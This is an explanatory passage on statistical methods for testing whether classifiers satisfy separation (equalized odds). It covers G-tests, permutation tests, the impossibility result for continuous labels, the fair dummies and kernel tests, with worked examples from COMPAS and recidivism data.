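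The Šidák correction uses the independence to reach 5 percent exactly. It solves 1 − (1 − α′)² = 0.05 for the level α′ of each test, which gives

α′ = 1 − √0.95 = 0.0253

With two tests, the choice between 0.025 and 0.0253 hardly matters, but making one of the corrections does. The need for correction grows when an auditor compares many groups.

### One test for all strata

The G-test avoids the problem by testing all strata at once, and its statistic is a multiple of the plug-in estimate of CMI. The test compares how well two descriptions fit the data. One gives everyone in a stratum the same distribution of predictions, as separation requires, and the other gives each group in the stratum its own distribution. The auditor fits both by using the observed frequencies as probabilities and calculates how probable each description makes the observed predictions.

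For a person in group a with label y and prediction ŷ, the logarithms of these two probabilities differ by ln [P(ŷ | a, y) / P(ŷ | y)]. The plug-in CMI is the average of this quantity over the sample, so adding it up over all n people gives n times the plug-in CMI. The test statistic is twice that sum:

G = 2n × (plug-in CMI)

If separation holds and the sample is large, G approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. The number of squares in the sum is called the degrees of freedom. With K_Y labels, K_Ŷ predicted classes and K_A groups, it is

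K_Y (K_Ŷ − 1)(K_A − 1)

*Bayesian Network Structure Learning with Permutation Tests* and other work on conditional independence use the same formula. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) lists such contingency-table tests as one of six families of methods for inferring causes from data.

The degrees of freedom equal the number of equalities that separation requires, which is two for a binary system with two groups and 48 for the earlier triage system with five groups of patients. The mean of a chi-squared variable equals its degrees of freedom. This agrees with the bias of the plug-in estimate, which is the degrees of freedom divided by 2n, because G is 2n times that estimate. For the triage system, G therefore averages about 48 even if separation holds, and the test rejects separation at the 5 percent level only if G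 exceeds 65.2.

For COMPAS, the stratum of defendants with no new arrest contributes 166.9 to G and the other stratum 108.3, for a total of 275.2 on 2 degrees of freedom, compared with a 5 percent threshold of 5.99. With 2 degrees of freedom, the p-value is e^(−G/2), which here is about 10⁻⁶⁰. It is this small mostly because the sample is large. If the same rates had come from 100 defendants instead of 6,150, G would have been 4.5 and the p-value 11 percent, although CMI would have been the same.

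Like the bias formula, the test applies only to hard counts. Multiplying a soft-count CMI by 2n does not produce a chi-squared variable.

### How the G-test relates to the z-tests

For two groups and binary predictions, the G-test is nearly the same as adding up squared z values. In the small-gap approximation, the information in a stratum of n_y people is w₀w₁Δ²/(2p(1 − p)), where w₀ and w₁ are the groups' shares. Multiplying by 2n_y gives

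n_y w₀w₁Δ² / (p(1 − p)) = Δ² / ( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) )

The right-hand side is the square of a z statistic whose standard error uses the common rate p for both groups. Many textbooks prefer this "pooled" version because the groups share one rate under the null hypothesis. The right-hand side is also Pearson's chi-squared statistic for the stratum's table. Marinescu (2026), in *Mutual Information second order expansion is the Pearson's chi-square statistic*, proves that for tables of any size, Pearson's statistic is the second-order term in the expansion of G, and the remainder depends on third derivatives. For COMPAS, the pooled z values are 12.8 and 10.5, and their squares add up to 273.6, close to the G of 275.2.

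The two approaches can still give different results. If both z values are 1.9, neither z-test rejects, even without a correction, but the squares sum to 7.2 and the G-test rejects. If one z value is 2.3 and the other is 0, the Bonferroni-corrected z-test rejects, but the squares sum to only 5.3 and the G-test does not. The G-test is thus better at detecting moderate gaps in both strata, and the z-tests are better at detecting a gap in just one. The auditor has to choose between them before seeing the data, because running both and reporting whichever rejects would raise the false alarm rate again.

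Like CMI, G does not show which group is worse off, so the audit report should include the rates and their z values even when the audit uses the G-test to decide whether separation is violated.

### When the gaps have opposite signs

Another well-known method for stratified tables, the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, is less suited to separation. For each stratum it takes O, the number of people in group 1 whom the system predicts to be 1, and E, the number one would expect if both groups had the same rate. It then adds up the differences before squaring:

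CMH = ( Σ_y (O_y − E_y) )² / Σ_y V_y

V_y is the variance of O_y when separation holds. The statistic has one degree of freedom however many strata there are. The test works well for COMPAS because the differences in both strata have the same sign and add up. Black defendants received 174 more high ratings than expected among those with no new arrest and 126 more among those with a new arrest. The statistic is 273, almost as large as G.

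But each difference O − E equals n_y w₀w₁Δ, so it has the same sign as the gap, and gaps with opposite signs can cancel, as they can in the average odds difference. In the previous section's simulated classifier, the true positive rate is 8 points higher in group 1 and the false positive rate is 8 points lower. In a sample of 1,000 that matches the population exactly, the classifier predicts 1 for 231 people in group 1 with label 1, where equal rates would give 221.1, and for 81 people in group 1 with label 0, where equal rates would give 90.9. The differences are +9.9 and −9.9, so the statistic is zero and the p-value is 1.

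A larger sample would not help, because the differences cancel in the population too. For the same table, the G-test gives a statistic of 8.3 and a p-value of 1.6 percent. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test suits only an auditor who wants to detect a difference between groups that has the same direction in every stratum and is willing to miss other violations of separation.

### When there are few cases

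The z-tests and the G-test rely on large-sample approximations. Xi and colleagues consider the z-test usable if the stratum contains at least 30 people. That condition is too weak, because a stratum with 28 people from one group and two from the other would meet it. *Mutual information of Contingency Tables and Related Inequalities* (2014) mentions a stricter common recommendation of at least 10 observations in each cell when a test has one degree of freedom.

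In the earlier example of eight defendants with no new arrest, Xi and colleagues' formula cannot be used, because sample rates of 100 and 0 percent make the standard error zero. The pooled version gives a z of 2.83 and a p-value of 0.5 percent, and the G-test gives a p-value of 0.09 percent. Both are below the correct p-value of 2.9 percent, which comes from the earlier count of 70 possible sets.

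That count is an instance of Fisher's exact test. The test holds fixed the sizes of the groups, n₁ and n₀, and the total number of positive predictions, m. If the rates are equal, the probability that exactly k of the positive predictions fall in group 1 is

C(n₁, k) · C(n₀, m − k) / C(n₁ + n₀, m)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities over all outcomes that are no more likely than the observed one. No approximation is involved, so the Type I error rate never exceeds the chosen level.

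However, the test can be very strict when there are few cases. With four people per group, the smallest possible p-value is 2.9 percent, so an auditor who tests both strata and lowers the significance level to 2.5 percent can never reject the null hypothesis.

Shuffling solves this problem and also works for any number of classes and groups. The auditor computes G, randomly reassigns the group memberships among people who have the same true label, and computes G again. Each person keeps their label and prediction. If separation holds, predictions within a stratum have nothing to do with group membership, so every reassignment is as likely as the one in the data. After B shuffles, of which b give a G at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is

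p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

The ones are added because the real data is also one of the possible arrangements. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which four of 999 shuffles reach the observed value, so the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. The calculation is exact, meaning that the Type I error rate stays at or below the chosen level in samples of any size.

The shuffle covers all strata together, so it can detect violations that separate Fisher tests miss. Suppose the audit also includes eight defendants with a new arrest, and again the system rates all four members of one group high and none of the other four. There are 70 × 70, or 4,900, ways to assign group memberships, and only four are as extreme. The p-value is 0.08 percent, whereas two Fisher tests with a Bonferroni correction could not have rejected separation.

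The shuffling has to stay within strata. DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, simulated shuffling group membership across the whole sample instead. Their two groups of 200 people had the same false positive and false negative rates, both 10 percent, so separation held. But the true label was 1 for about 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other. With the plain difference in false negative rates as the statistic, the test wrongly reported a violation 12.2 percent of the time at the 5 percent level.

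This happens because the real data have about 160 people with label 1 in one group and 40 in the other, but after a shuffle each group has about 100. Comparing equal groups is less noisy, so the shuffled differences are too small and the real one looks unusual too often. Dividing each difference by its estimated standard error reduced the false alarm rate to 4.9 percent. DiCiccio and colleagues also describe shuffling within each label, which they note remains exact even if a label is more common in one group. Their condition for exactness is that the model's input features have the same distribution in both groups for each label, but separation is enough if the statistic depends only on predictions, groups and labels.

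A valid p-value does not make up for a lack of data. Xu's smaller census dataset has too few people to fill the tables for its 20 occupations, so the chi-squared distribution does not reliably approximate the distribution of G. Shuffling would give a valid p-value, but many strata would contain only one or two people from some groups, and a stratum with members of only one group contributes nothing to the test. *Conditional Independence Testing for Discrete Distributions* (2023) analyses the extreme case where the number of strata grows faster than the number of cases, and finds both the chi-squared test and the G-test suboptimal. An auditor can merge similar occupations, but merging predicted classes may hide a violation, as it did in the triage example.

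### Testing recidivism models

Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, instead used cross-validation to test four models for racial bias. The data come from a forecasting competition that the US National Institute of Justice held in 2021, and describe people whom Georgia released from prison to parole between 2013 and 2015. Recidivism here means an arrest for a new felony or misdemeanor (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022, *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*). Joshi reports 250,000 observations, but the dataset has 25,835 people according to Mohler (2024), in *NIJ Recidivism Challenge Dataset*, and the counts in Joshi's tables add up to about 25,750.

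In cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into parts called folds, trains the model on all folds but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats until every fold has served as the test set. Joshi used 250 folds, which gave 250 values of each error rate for Black people and 250 for white people. Joshi compared these with two-sample t-tests, which are related to the z-test and compare averages. Equalized odds required two t-tests per model, each at a Bonferroni-corrected level of 0.025. Both were one-sided, so they could detect only disparities that disadvantaged Black people.

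Joshi calls a prediction of no recidivism "positive", but the table below uses the same coding as for COMPAS, where 1 means a new arrest. It gives gaps as Black minus white.

| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate gap | Joshi's t | Approximate z | True positive rate gap | Joshi's t | Approximate z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 65.6% | 4.2 points | 33.5 | 4.4 | −0.1 points | −2.0 | −0.2 |
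| Linear discriminant analysis | 71.5% | 7.1 points | 76.8 | 7.5 | 1.8 points | 30.4 | 2.7 |
| Random forest | 72.2% | 8.8 points | 93.3 | 9.2 | 2.9 points | 53.1 | 4.7 |
| Gradient boosting | 73.7% | 5.4 points | 64.2 | 5.8 | 2.2 points | 38.6 | 3.4 |

Joshi reports a p-value of 0 for seven of the eight tests and 0.979 for the true positive rates of logistic regression. At least one test rejects the null hypothesis for each model, so Joshi concludes that all four violate equalized odds. The gaps are much smaller than the COMPAS gaps of about 20 points.

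The t values are far too large for a dataset of this size. The "Approximate z" columns estimate the results of ordinary z-tests on all the held-out predictions pooled together. These estimates use Joshi's accuracies and prediction counts, along with group sizes derived from White and colleagues' figures, and assume that the outcome is a new arrest within three years. By this calculation, about 6,100 Black and 4,800 white people had no new arrest. For logistic regression, the 4.2-point gap then has a standard error of almost one point, so z is 4.4, whereas the t value is 33.5.

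A t-test on 250 separate folds should have given nearly the same result, because the folds are the dataset cut into pieces. Each fold would hold about 103 people, including only about 19 white people with no new arrest. A rate based on 19 people varies by about 11 points from fold to fold, but a t value of 33.5 would require the rates to vary by only about 1.4 points.

One well-known problem with such t-tests is that any two training sets in cross-validation share most of their data, so the results from different folds are not independent. The variation between folds therefore understates the uncertainty of their average, as *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) explains. A common remedy, the Nadeau-Bengio correction, enlarges the standard error according to the ratio of test cases to training cases. In an example from *Model validation in machine learning*,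 with 50 comparisons and test sets a ninth the size of the training sets, the correction lowers t from 4.42 to 1.73 and raises the p-value from 0.00006 to 0.09.

With 250 true folds, though, the correction would reduce Joshi's t value of 33.5 only to about 24. The test sets may therefore have overlapped as well, so the t-test may have counted the same people many times. If each test set had been a random 30 percent of the data, the correction would divide the t values by about ten. The four values for the false positive rate would then lie between 3.2 and 9.0, close to the approximate z values.

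Joshi's main conclusion still holds with the approximate z values, since all four false positive rate gaps remain significant at the corrected level. But cross-validation is an indirect way to reach it, because it measures a training method's average performance over many slightly different models, while a parole board would use one particular model. The z-tests or the G-test on a single held-out test set would assess that model directly.

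The choice of one-sided tests is harder to defend. Joshi argues that a disparity is a violation only if it harms Black people, but separation requires equal rates, so a gap in either direction violates it. The one-sided design also led to a misreading. For logistic regression, Black people with a new arrest were 0.1 points more likely to get a mistaken prediction of no recidivism, and Joshi describes this as a statistically significant case of "reverse discrimination". The test could not have shown that, since it was designed to detect only a gap in the other direction. Its two-sided p-value would be about 0.04, which is above the corrected level of 0.025, and an approximate z of −0.2 provides no evidence of a gap. A model that wrongly flagged white parolees far more often than Black ones, and also correctly flagged a larger share of the white parolees who were later arrested, would have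 passed both of Joshi's tests with p-values near 1.

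## What changes when the label or the prediction is a continuous number?

The tests for categories need several people in every cell of a table. When the prediction is a continuous score, hardly any two people receive the same one, but an auditor can use a different standard test. A continuous label is much harder to handle because hardly any two people belong to the same stratum, and no test works in that case without assumptions about the population.

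### Continuous scores with categorical labels

Suppose a lender's model predicts each applicant's probability of repaying, and the true label records whether they repaid. There are still only two strata, those who repaid and those who didn't, and each has many people. The auditor can therefore use a two-sample test in each stratum to compare the groups' distributions of predicted probabilities, and correct for running two tests, as with the two z-tests.

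The choice of test determines which violations the auditor can find. A t-test compares average scores. The Mann-Whitney test estimates how often a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other, and rejects the null hypothesis if that frequency is too far from one half. Both miss the earlier violation in which one group always scores 0.5 and the other scores 0.3 or 0.7 equally often, because the averages are equal and each group scores higher half the time.

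*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends the Brunner-Munzel test over the Mann-Whitney test because the latter assumes distributions of the same shape. That assumption matters little here, because separation implies identical shapes. The same work's more useful idea is to train a classifier to tell the groups apart and test whether it ranks them better than chance. A flexible classifier would soon learn that scores of exactly 0.5 belong to one group.

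The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test fits the criterion most directly. It compares the shares of the two groups that score above each possible cut-off, and its statistic is the largest difference. Among people who repaid, this is the largest gap in true positive rates that any cut-off applied to both groups could produce. Because the test searches all cut-offs, it requires a larger gap for significance. With 200 people per group, the gap must exceed about 14 percentage points to be significant at the 5 percent level. A z-test at one cut-off, fixed in advance, requires about 10 points if half the scores lie above it.

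### The optimal-transport test

*A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues, 2020) presents a test for logistic classifiers, which convert a weighted sum of a person's features into a probability. The test uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Its statistic is based on the distance from the sample to the nearest distribution under which the classifier would be fair. Only features can move, while each person's group and true label stay fixed. If a classifier gives women who repaid their loans lower average scores than men who repaid, the distance measures how far incomes, debts and other features would have to shift for the averages to agree.

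This test's null hypothesis is a "probabilistic" version of equalized odds, which is weaker than separation because it requires only that groups have equal average scores within each stratum. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) defines probabilistic equal opportunity in the same way, for people with label 1. Taskesen and colleagues chose the weaker condition because the share of people above a cut-off jumps when someone's score crosses it, which makes the distribution of the statistic hard to derive. The model with equal averages but different spreads satisfies their null hypothesis, despite the 50-point gap between groups in its decisions at a cut-off of 0.6.

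The test covers both strata at once, and it shows which shift in the data would make the classifier fair. Shuffling within strata can also give a joint test, although Taskesen and colleagues present joint testing as an advantage over permutation tests. For small gaps, the smallest such shift, as the test measures it, is proportional to the squared gap in average scores, so within a stratum the test should reject in nearly the same cases as a z-test on those averages. The test also requires the model and everyone's features, whereas the other tests described here need only Ŷ, A and Y.

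### Why a continuous label is harder

When the label is a continuous number, such as a person's medical costs, almost every stratum contains one person. Shuffling group memberships within strata then leaves the dataset unchanged, so the p-value is always 1 and the test never reports a violation, whether or not one exists.

Shah and Peters proved that every method faces a version of this problem. If a test's Type I error rate is at most α for every population in which the label is continuous and separation holds, then its power is at most α against every violation, however large the sample. With α at 5 percent, an auditor could do at least as well by ignoring the data and reporting a violation at random 5 percent of the time.

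The proof encodes one variable in the digits of another. Suppose a system that predicts exam marks violates separation, and the marks have many decimal places. Changing each mark's ninth decimal to 1 for boys and 0 for girls moves the mark by less than a hundred-millionth, so a test that doesn't react to such tiny differences will reject as often as before. But the mark now reveals the pupil's sex, so the prediction adds no information about sex beyond the mark. Separation therefore holds in the altered population, and every rejection there is a Type I error. A test at the 5 percent significance level can reject at most 5 percent of the time in the altered population, and so also in the original one.

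A test could inspect the ninth decimal. The proof deals with this by considering many hiding places that barely overlap and showing that, for any given test, at least one works.

The theorem requires only the label to be continuous. The prediction can be a yes-or-no decision, and the sensitive attribute can be a category. Every recorded label has finitely many digits, so it is technically a category too, but this doesn't help in practice because a stratum with only one person still contributes nothing to the test.

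The theorem holds even though some violations are not close to separation. Shah and Peters show that some distributions violating separation differ from every distribution satisfying it by at least 1/24 in total variation, so the probability of some event differs by at least about 4 percentage points. Detecting these violations is hard because a single test has to avoid false alarms under all the distributions satisfying separation, including very strange ones.

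The solution is to exclude strange populations like the altered one, where the share of boys would jump between 0 and 100 percent as the mark changed by a billionth. An auditor can do this by assuming that the share changes smoothly with the mark. If the auditor knows the share of each group at every label, P(A | Y), there are valid tests with real power. In both cases, a test can raise false alarms more often than intended if what the auditor assumes is wrong.

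### Sorting labels into bins

One can divide the labels into bins, such as marks from 50 to 60, and treat each bin as a stratum, but people in the same bin still have different labels. If one group tends to have higher labels within a bin, a system that tracks the label will give that group higher predictions there even when separation holds. Shah and Peters describe an early kernel-based test that does something similar to binning, by clustering the values of the conditioning variable and shuffling within clusters.

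Suppose marks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 in two groups, with averages of 60 and 50. In a narrow bin of width w, the groups' average marks differ by approximately

(60 − 50) / 15² × w² / 12

For bins of 10 marks, the gap is 0.37 marks. A perfect predictor, which always satisfies separation, would show the same gap in its predictions. With about 470 people from each group in the bin, a z-test at the 5 percent level would wrongly reject separation about half the time, and more often with more people.

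Halving the width of the bins cuts the gap to a quarter but leaves about half as many people in each bin. The false alarm is also easy to believe, because the system appears to favour the group with the higher marks, a bias an auditor may expect. Binning is reasonable only if the groups' labels hardly differ within a bin, which an auditor can check by comparing their averages.

### Testing the covariance of residuals

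Shah and Peters propose a test that needs no bins. It uses two regressions on the label, one for the prediction and one for the sensitive attribute. With A coded as 0 or 1, let f̂(Y) be the estimated average prediction at label Y, and ĝ(Y) the estimated share of group 1. The residuals are what the label leaves unexplained. For each person i, the auditor multiplies the two residuals:

R_i = (Ŷ_i − f̂(Y_i)) × (A_i − ĝ(Y_i))

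If people in group 1 tend to get higher predictions than others with the same label, these products are positive on average. The statistic is

T = √n × mean(R) / sd(R)

If separation holds and the regressions are accurate enough, T is approximately standard normal in large samples, so the auditor rejects separation when |T| exceeds 1.96.

The main requirement for the two regressions to be "good enough" is fairly mild: the product of their mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n. Under separation, an error in one regression does little harm by itself because it is multiplied by the other regression's residual, which is noise and averages out. Only the product of the two errors accumulates. As a rough guide, with 10,000 cases the typical error should be well below 10 percentage points for the group share and a tenth of a standard deviation for the prediction.

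The test can detect only violations that produce a nonzero average covariance between prediction and group. It misses a system whose predictions have the same average in both groups but vary more in one. It also misses gaps that cancel across labels, for example when predictions for girls are too low at low marks and too high at high marks. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test has the same weakness because the sum of the differences O − E that it uses equals the sum of the products R when labels and predictions are binary and the regressions are observed frequencies.

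An auditor can detect more kinds of violation by applying the test to several functions of the prediction and label, chosen before seeing the data, and using the largest |T|. Including the square of the prediction reveals differences in spread, and including the product of the prediction and the label can reveal gaps between groups that change sign as the label varies. The threshold must then be higher, and Shah and Peters calculate it by simulating the largest of several correlated normal variables.

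Shah and Peters show with an example that testing whether the two residuals are fully independent, rather than just uncorrelated, can raise false alarms. Suppose predictions of medical costs are less precise for people with high costs, and the groups are also more evenly mixed among those people. Both residuals then vary more at high costs, which makes them dependent even if separation holds.

### The fair dummies test

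Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, start from P(A | Y) instead. They give each person a substitute attribute, a "fair dummy", drawn at random from the groups in the proportions found at that person's label. Because the draw ignores the prediction, the dummies satisfy separation by construction. If the real attribute does too, exchanging it for dummies makes no systematic difference. For numerical predictions, the test works as follows:

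1. Split the test data into two parts. On the first part, train a model r̂ to estimate the prediction Ŷ from A and Y.
2. On the second part, calculate the mean squared error of r̂ with the real attributes. Call it t*.
3. Draw a new set of dummies for everyone in the second part, and calculate the error again with the dummies in place of A. Repeat this K times to get errors t₁ to t_K.
4. Count how many of the dummy errors are at most t*, add one, and divide by K + 1. The result is the p-value.

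If separation fails, the real attributes help r̂ estimate the prediction and the dummies don't, so t* is smaller than nearly all the dummy errors and the p-value is low. The preprint prints the comparison in reverse, counting the dummy errors that are at least t*, which would give the clearest violations a p-value near 1. This must be a misprint, since the p-values that Romano and colleagues report make sense only with the comparison in the correct direction.

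If P(A | Y) is correct and the people are independent, the Type I error rate stays at or below the chosen level for any sample size. This holds for any statistic and any r̂, though a poor r̂ reduces power.

Romano and colleagues first tried the test on simulated data with two groups, one of them 90 percent of the population. Each person had two features, and the label depended only on one feature in the majority and only on the other in the minority. An ordinary linear regression fitted the majority much better, with a typical error of 1.79 compared with 4.96 for the minority, and the test gave a p-value of 0.001. They then trained a second linear model with a penalty for departing from equalized odds, and its p-value was 0.452. In the NeurIPS version, which swaps the group labels and has slightly different errors, the second model's p-value is 0.476.

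The second model's typical error was 3.07 for the minority and 3.35 for the majority, so it made the errors similar partly by predicting much worse for the majority. With this design, a linear model can't satisfy separation without making the majority's predictions much worse. Because the two groups are symmetric, it must give both features the same weight, and the best model that does so has a typical error of 3.02 for everyone.

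### Results on real data

The experiments on real data used three datasets. In a survey of medical expenditure, the models predicted how much 15,656 people used medical services, with race as the sensitive attribute. In the Communities and Crime dataset, they predicted violent crime in 1,994 communities, grouped by whether more than 10 percent of residents were Black. The third dataset has 12,958 nursery school applications, sorted into four classes, with the family's financial standing as the sensitive attribute. Romano and colleagues randomly split each dataset 20 times, using 60 percent to train the model, 20 percent to fit r̂ and 20 percent for the test.

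Models trained without regard to fairness had low p-values on all three datasets. After training with the fair dummies penalty, or with either of two rival methods, the p-values were spread between 0 and 1, as separation would produce. The exception was a linear model trained with a rival method on the nursery data, which still appeared to violate equalized odds. Fair training made the predictions slightly less accurate on the first two datasets and much less accurate on the nursery data.

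The high p-values after fair training are weaker evidence than the low ones before it. A test with little power can produce p-values spread between 0 and 1 even when separation is violated, and each crime test set had only about 400 communities. Romano and colleagues also tuned each training method once on the entire dataset, partly to pass the fair dummies test, and they acknowledge that this makes the results somewhat optimistic. A NeurIPS reviewer (2020) suggested reporting the size of the violations as well as p-values.

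### When P(A | Y) is wrong

Auditors rarely know P(A | Y), so they have to estimate it. Romano and colleagues use Bayes' rule, combining the size of each group with a smoothed estimate of its label distribution. If the estimate of P(A | Y) is wrong, the dummy attributes drawn from it relate to the label differently from the real attribute, and the test can reject separation even when it holds.

Suppose again that two equally large groups have average marks of 60 and 50, each with a standard deviation of 15, and that the system predicts every mark perfectly. The auditor smooths the curves too much, which raises their standard deviation to 16.8 and makes the estimated link between mark and group too weak. The test statistic is the gap between the groups' average predictions. The real gap is 10 marks, but the dummy groups differ by about 8.3. With 1,000 pupils, the dummy gaps have a standard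 deviation of about 0.9, so this perfect system would fail a two-sided test at the 5 percent level about half the time. An auditor who drew the dummies without using the label would be testing independence instead of separation.

The squared error of r̂ is a safer statistic. If r̂ correctly estimates the average prediction at each label, then under separation its estimate doesn't depend on the group, so replacing the real attributes with dummies doesn't increase the error, even if the dummies are drawn in the wrong proportions. A systematic false alarm therefore requires both a wrong P(A | Y) and a badly fitting r̂. The covariance test is similar in that an error in one regression has little effect by itself.

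P(A | Y) doesn't involve the predictions, so the auditor can estimate it from people the system has never assessed. An exam board, for example, could use the marks of all its past pupils if the relation between marks and groups hasn't changed. One NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper said very little about how to estimate P(A | Y), particularly for continuous attributes such as age. For these, the published version suggests quantile regression, which estimates the attribute's percentiles at each label.

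### An earlier kernel test

Romano and colleagues call their test the first formal test of equalized odds. This is hard to accept for categorical data, since the standard tests for stratified tables are much older. There was also a precedent for continuous data. In *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017) showed that equalized odds is a special case of a criterion called conditional parity, and tested that criterion with a kernel method that Zhang and colleagues had published in 2012.

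A kernel implicitly represents a very large set of functions of the values it compares. The kernel test first removes what the label can predict about the sensitive attribute and about functions of the prediction and label. It then sums the squared covariances between the residuals over all these functions. Under technical conditions, this sum is zero in the population only if separation holds, so differences in spread and gaps with opposite signs make it positive. When separation holds, the test statistic is distributed approximately as a weighted sum of squared normal variables in large samples.

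Shah and Peters call this test's guarantee "pointwise", meaning that for any one population that satisfies separation, the false alarm rate approaches the chosen level as the sample grows. But no single sample size works for all such populations, so the auditor can't know whether a given sample is large enough.

Ritov and colleagues applied the test to car insurance quotes, using data that ProPublica collected. Every quote was for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with a Toyota Camry, and only the zip code varied. The quote is the prediction, the average loss per insured car in the zip code is the label, and the minority share of the population is the sensitive attribute. All three are continuous. In California, the p-value was below 0.001 for seven of nine insurers. For the other two, Berkshire Hathaway and Mercury, it was 0.488 and 0.925. In Illinois and Texas, it was below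 0.001 for every insurer tested.

These p-values are probably too small, because the test treats neighbouring zip codes as independent when they tend to resemble each other. The p-values also don't measure the size of the difference. For one insurer, Ritov and colleagues estimated that white customers paid $1.54 less than the risk in their area predicted and minority customers paid $1.65 more. This estimate unrealistically assumes that every zip code had the same number of insured cars.

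Turning a continuous attribute into categories can hide evidence of a violation, as the same data show. For the insurer Progressive, the p-value was below 0.001 when minority share was treated as a continuous number. When Ritov and colleagues split zip codes into two groups by minority share, the p-value was 0.698 with the cutoff at 30 percent, 0.002 at 40 percent and 0.110 at 70 percent. Two groups can have similar quotes even when quotes vary with minority share within each group.

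Romano and colleagues' claim to be first is therefore too broad. Their contribution was to apply resampling to the problem, which allows any statistic and gives an exact guarantee when P(A | Y) is known. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that even this seems to follow directly from an existing method, the Holdout Randomization Test. More recently, *Kernel-Based Equalized Odds* (Ni and Huo, 2025) defines a kernel measure of violations and derives a bound on its estimation error, which the paper proposes as a certificate of compliance.

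### Several sensitive attributes at once

A system can satisfy separation for race and for sex but violate it for their combination, for example by underestimating the label only for Black women and white men. Testing race, sex and age together requires dummy variables for combinations of all three. P(A | Y) is then the joint distribution of these attributes at every value of the label, which is very hard to estimate.

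Lai and Guan (2024), in *FairICP*, avoid this with what they call inverse conditional permutation. They don't invent new attributes. Instead, they redistribute the real combinations among the people in the sample, so that each person receives someone else's race, sex and age as a set. Let π(i) be the person whose attributes go to person i. To respect the relation between attributes and labels, a permutation π should have a probability proportional to the product over all people of

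P(A_π(i) | Y_i) = P(Y_i | A_π(i)) × P(A_π(i)) / P(Y_i)

The equation is Bayes' rule. Every permutation uses the same attributes and the same labels, so the factors P(A) and P(Y) have the same product and cancel. This leaves only P(Y | A), the distribution of a single number given the attributes, which an ordinary regression model can estimate. The method is named for how Lai and Guan generate the permutation. They permute the labels given the attributes, then apply the inverse permutation to the attributes.

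With two pupils, the only choice is whether to swap their groups. Suppose a pupil from the group that averages 60 has a mark of 70, and a pupil from the group that averages 50 has a mark of 50. With a standard deviation of 15, the odds against swapping are exp(10 × 20 / 225), or 2.4 to 1, so they swap with a probability of 29 percent. If their marks were 61 and 59, the probability would be 48 percent. If their marks were the same, it would be 50 percent, as in ordinary shuffling within a stratum. The method is a softer version of binning, in which people with similar labels are more likely to swap attributes than people with very different ones.

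Lai and Guan measure violations with the kernel partial correlation coefficient, which grows with the dependence between prediction and attributes. The p-value should therefore count the permutations whose coefficient is at least as large as the real one. Their 2024 preprint instead counts those whose coefficient is at most the real one, so a severe violation that exceeds all the permuted values would receive a p-value of 1. The preprint by Romano and colleagues has the reverse mistake. Their fair dummies test uses an error, which calls for the inequality that Lai and Guan print, but their preprint gives the one that suits a dependence measure. Programmers can catch either mistake by first running the test on a system with an obvious violation and checking that the p-value is low.

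As with fair dummies, the guarantee depends on how accurately the distribution is estimated. If the model for P(Y | A) is wrong, for example because it doesn't account for marks varying more in one group, the permuted attributes won't have the same relationship to the labels as the real attributes do.

### Estimating CMI with classifiers

For continuous data there are no cells to count, so the plug-in estimate of CMI isn't available. One could estimate the density of predictions at every label in every group, but this takes a lot of data. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020), in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, turn the problem around. By Bayes' rule,

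P(ŷ | a, y) / P(ŷ | y) = P(a | y, ŷ) / P(a | y)

The left side, whose logarithm CMI averages, is a ratio of densities of a continuous variable. The right side contains only probabilities of belonging to a group, which a classifier can estimate. The auditor trains two classifiers to predict the sensitive attribute, one from the label and the prediction, and one from the label alone. With ρ for their estimated probabilities, the estimate is

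CMI ≈ (1/n) Σ_i ln [ ρ(a_i | y_i, ŷ_i) / ρ(a_i | y_i) ]

Suppose the probability of a person's actual group is 50 percent given the label alone. If adding the prediction raises it to 60 percent, that person contributes ln 1.2, or 0.18 nats. If adding the prediction lowers it to 40 percent, the person contributes ln 0.8, or −0.22 nats. When the label and prediction are categorical and observed frequencies serve as the classifiers' probabilities, the formula gives the plug-in estimate again.

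Steinberg and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated cases, normalizing conditional mutual information (CMI) to a scale from 0 to 1. When separation held, the estimate was −0.006. It was 0.890 when one group's predictions were shifted relative to the other's, and 0.324 when the groups' predictions differed only in their spread, a violation that comparing averages does not detect.

The method depends on how well the two classifiers fit. On new data, a classifier with wrong probabilities has a lower average log-probability than one with the true probabilities, and the shortfall is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. Subtracting one classifier's average from the other's gives, on average,

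estimate = CMI − (misfit with the prediction) + (misfit with the label alone)

If the classifier that uses the prediction fits poorly, it therefore hides violations. A simple logistic regression, for example, can't detect a violation in which the groups' predictions differ only in how widely they scatter. If the classifier that uses only the label fits poorly, the test can show a violation that doesn't exist. Suppose one group is common at both very low and very high labels, and the label-only classifier can represent only a steady rise or fall. A more flexible classifier that also has the prediction would then predict the group better even if separation holds, because it makes better use of the label. Using the same flexible type of model for both reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

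Small negative estimates, such as the −0.006 above, arise because the classifier with the extra input has more noise to fit. Steinberg and colleagues note that these negative values disappear if one evaluates the classifiers on their training data. That would be a bad remedy for an audit because it replaces a small downward error with an upward one. More seriously, they point out that when the classifier finds no dependence, it is hard to tell whether the system is fair or the classifier is inadequate.

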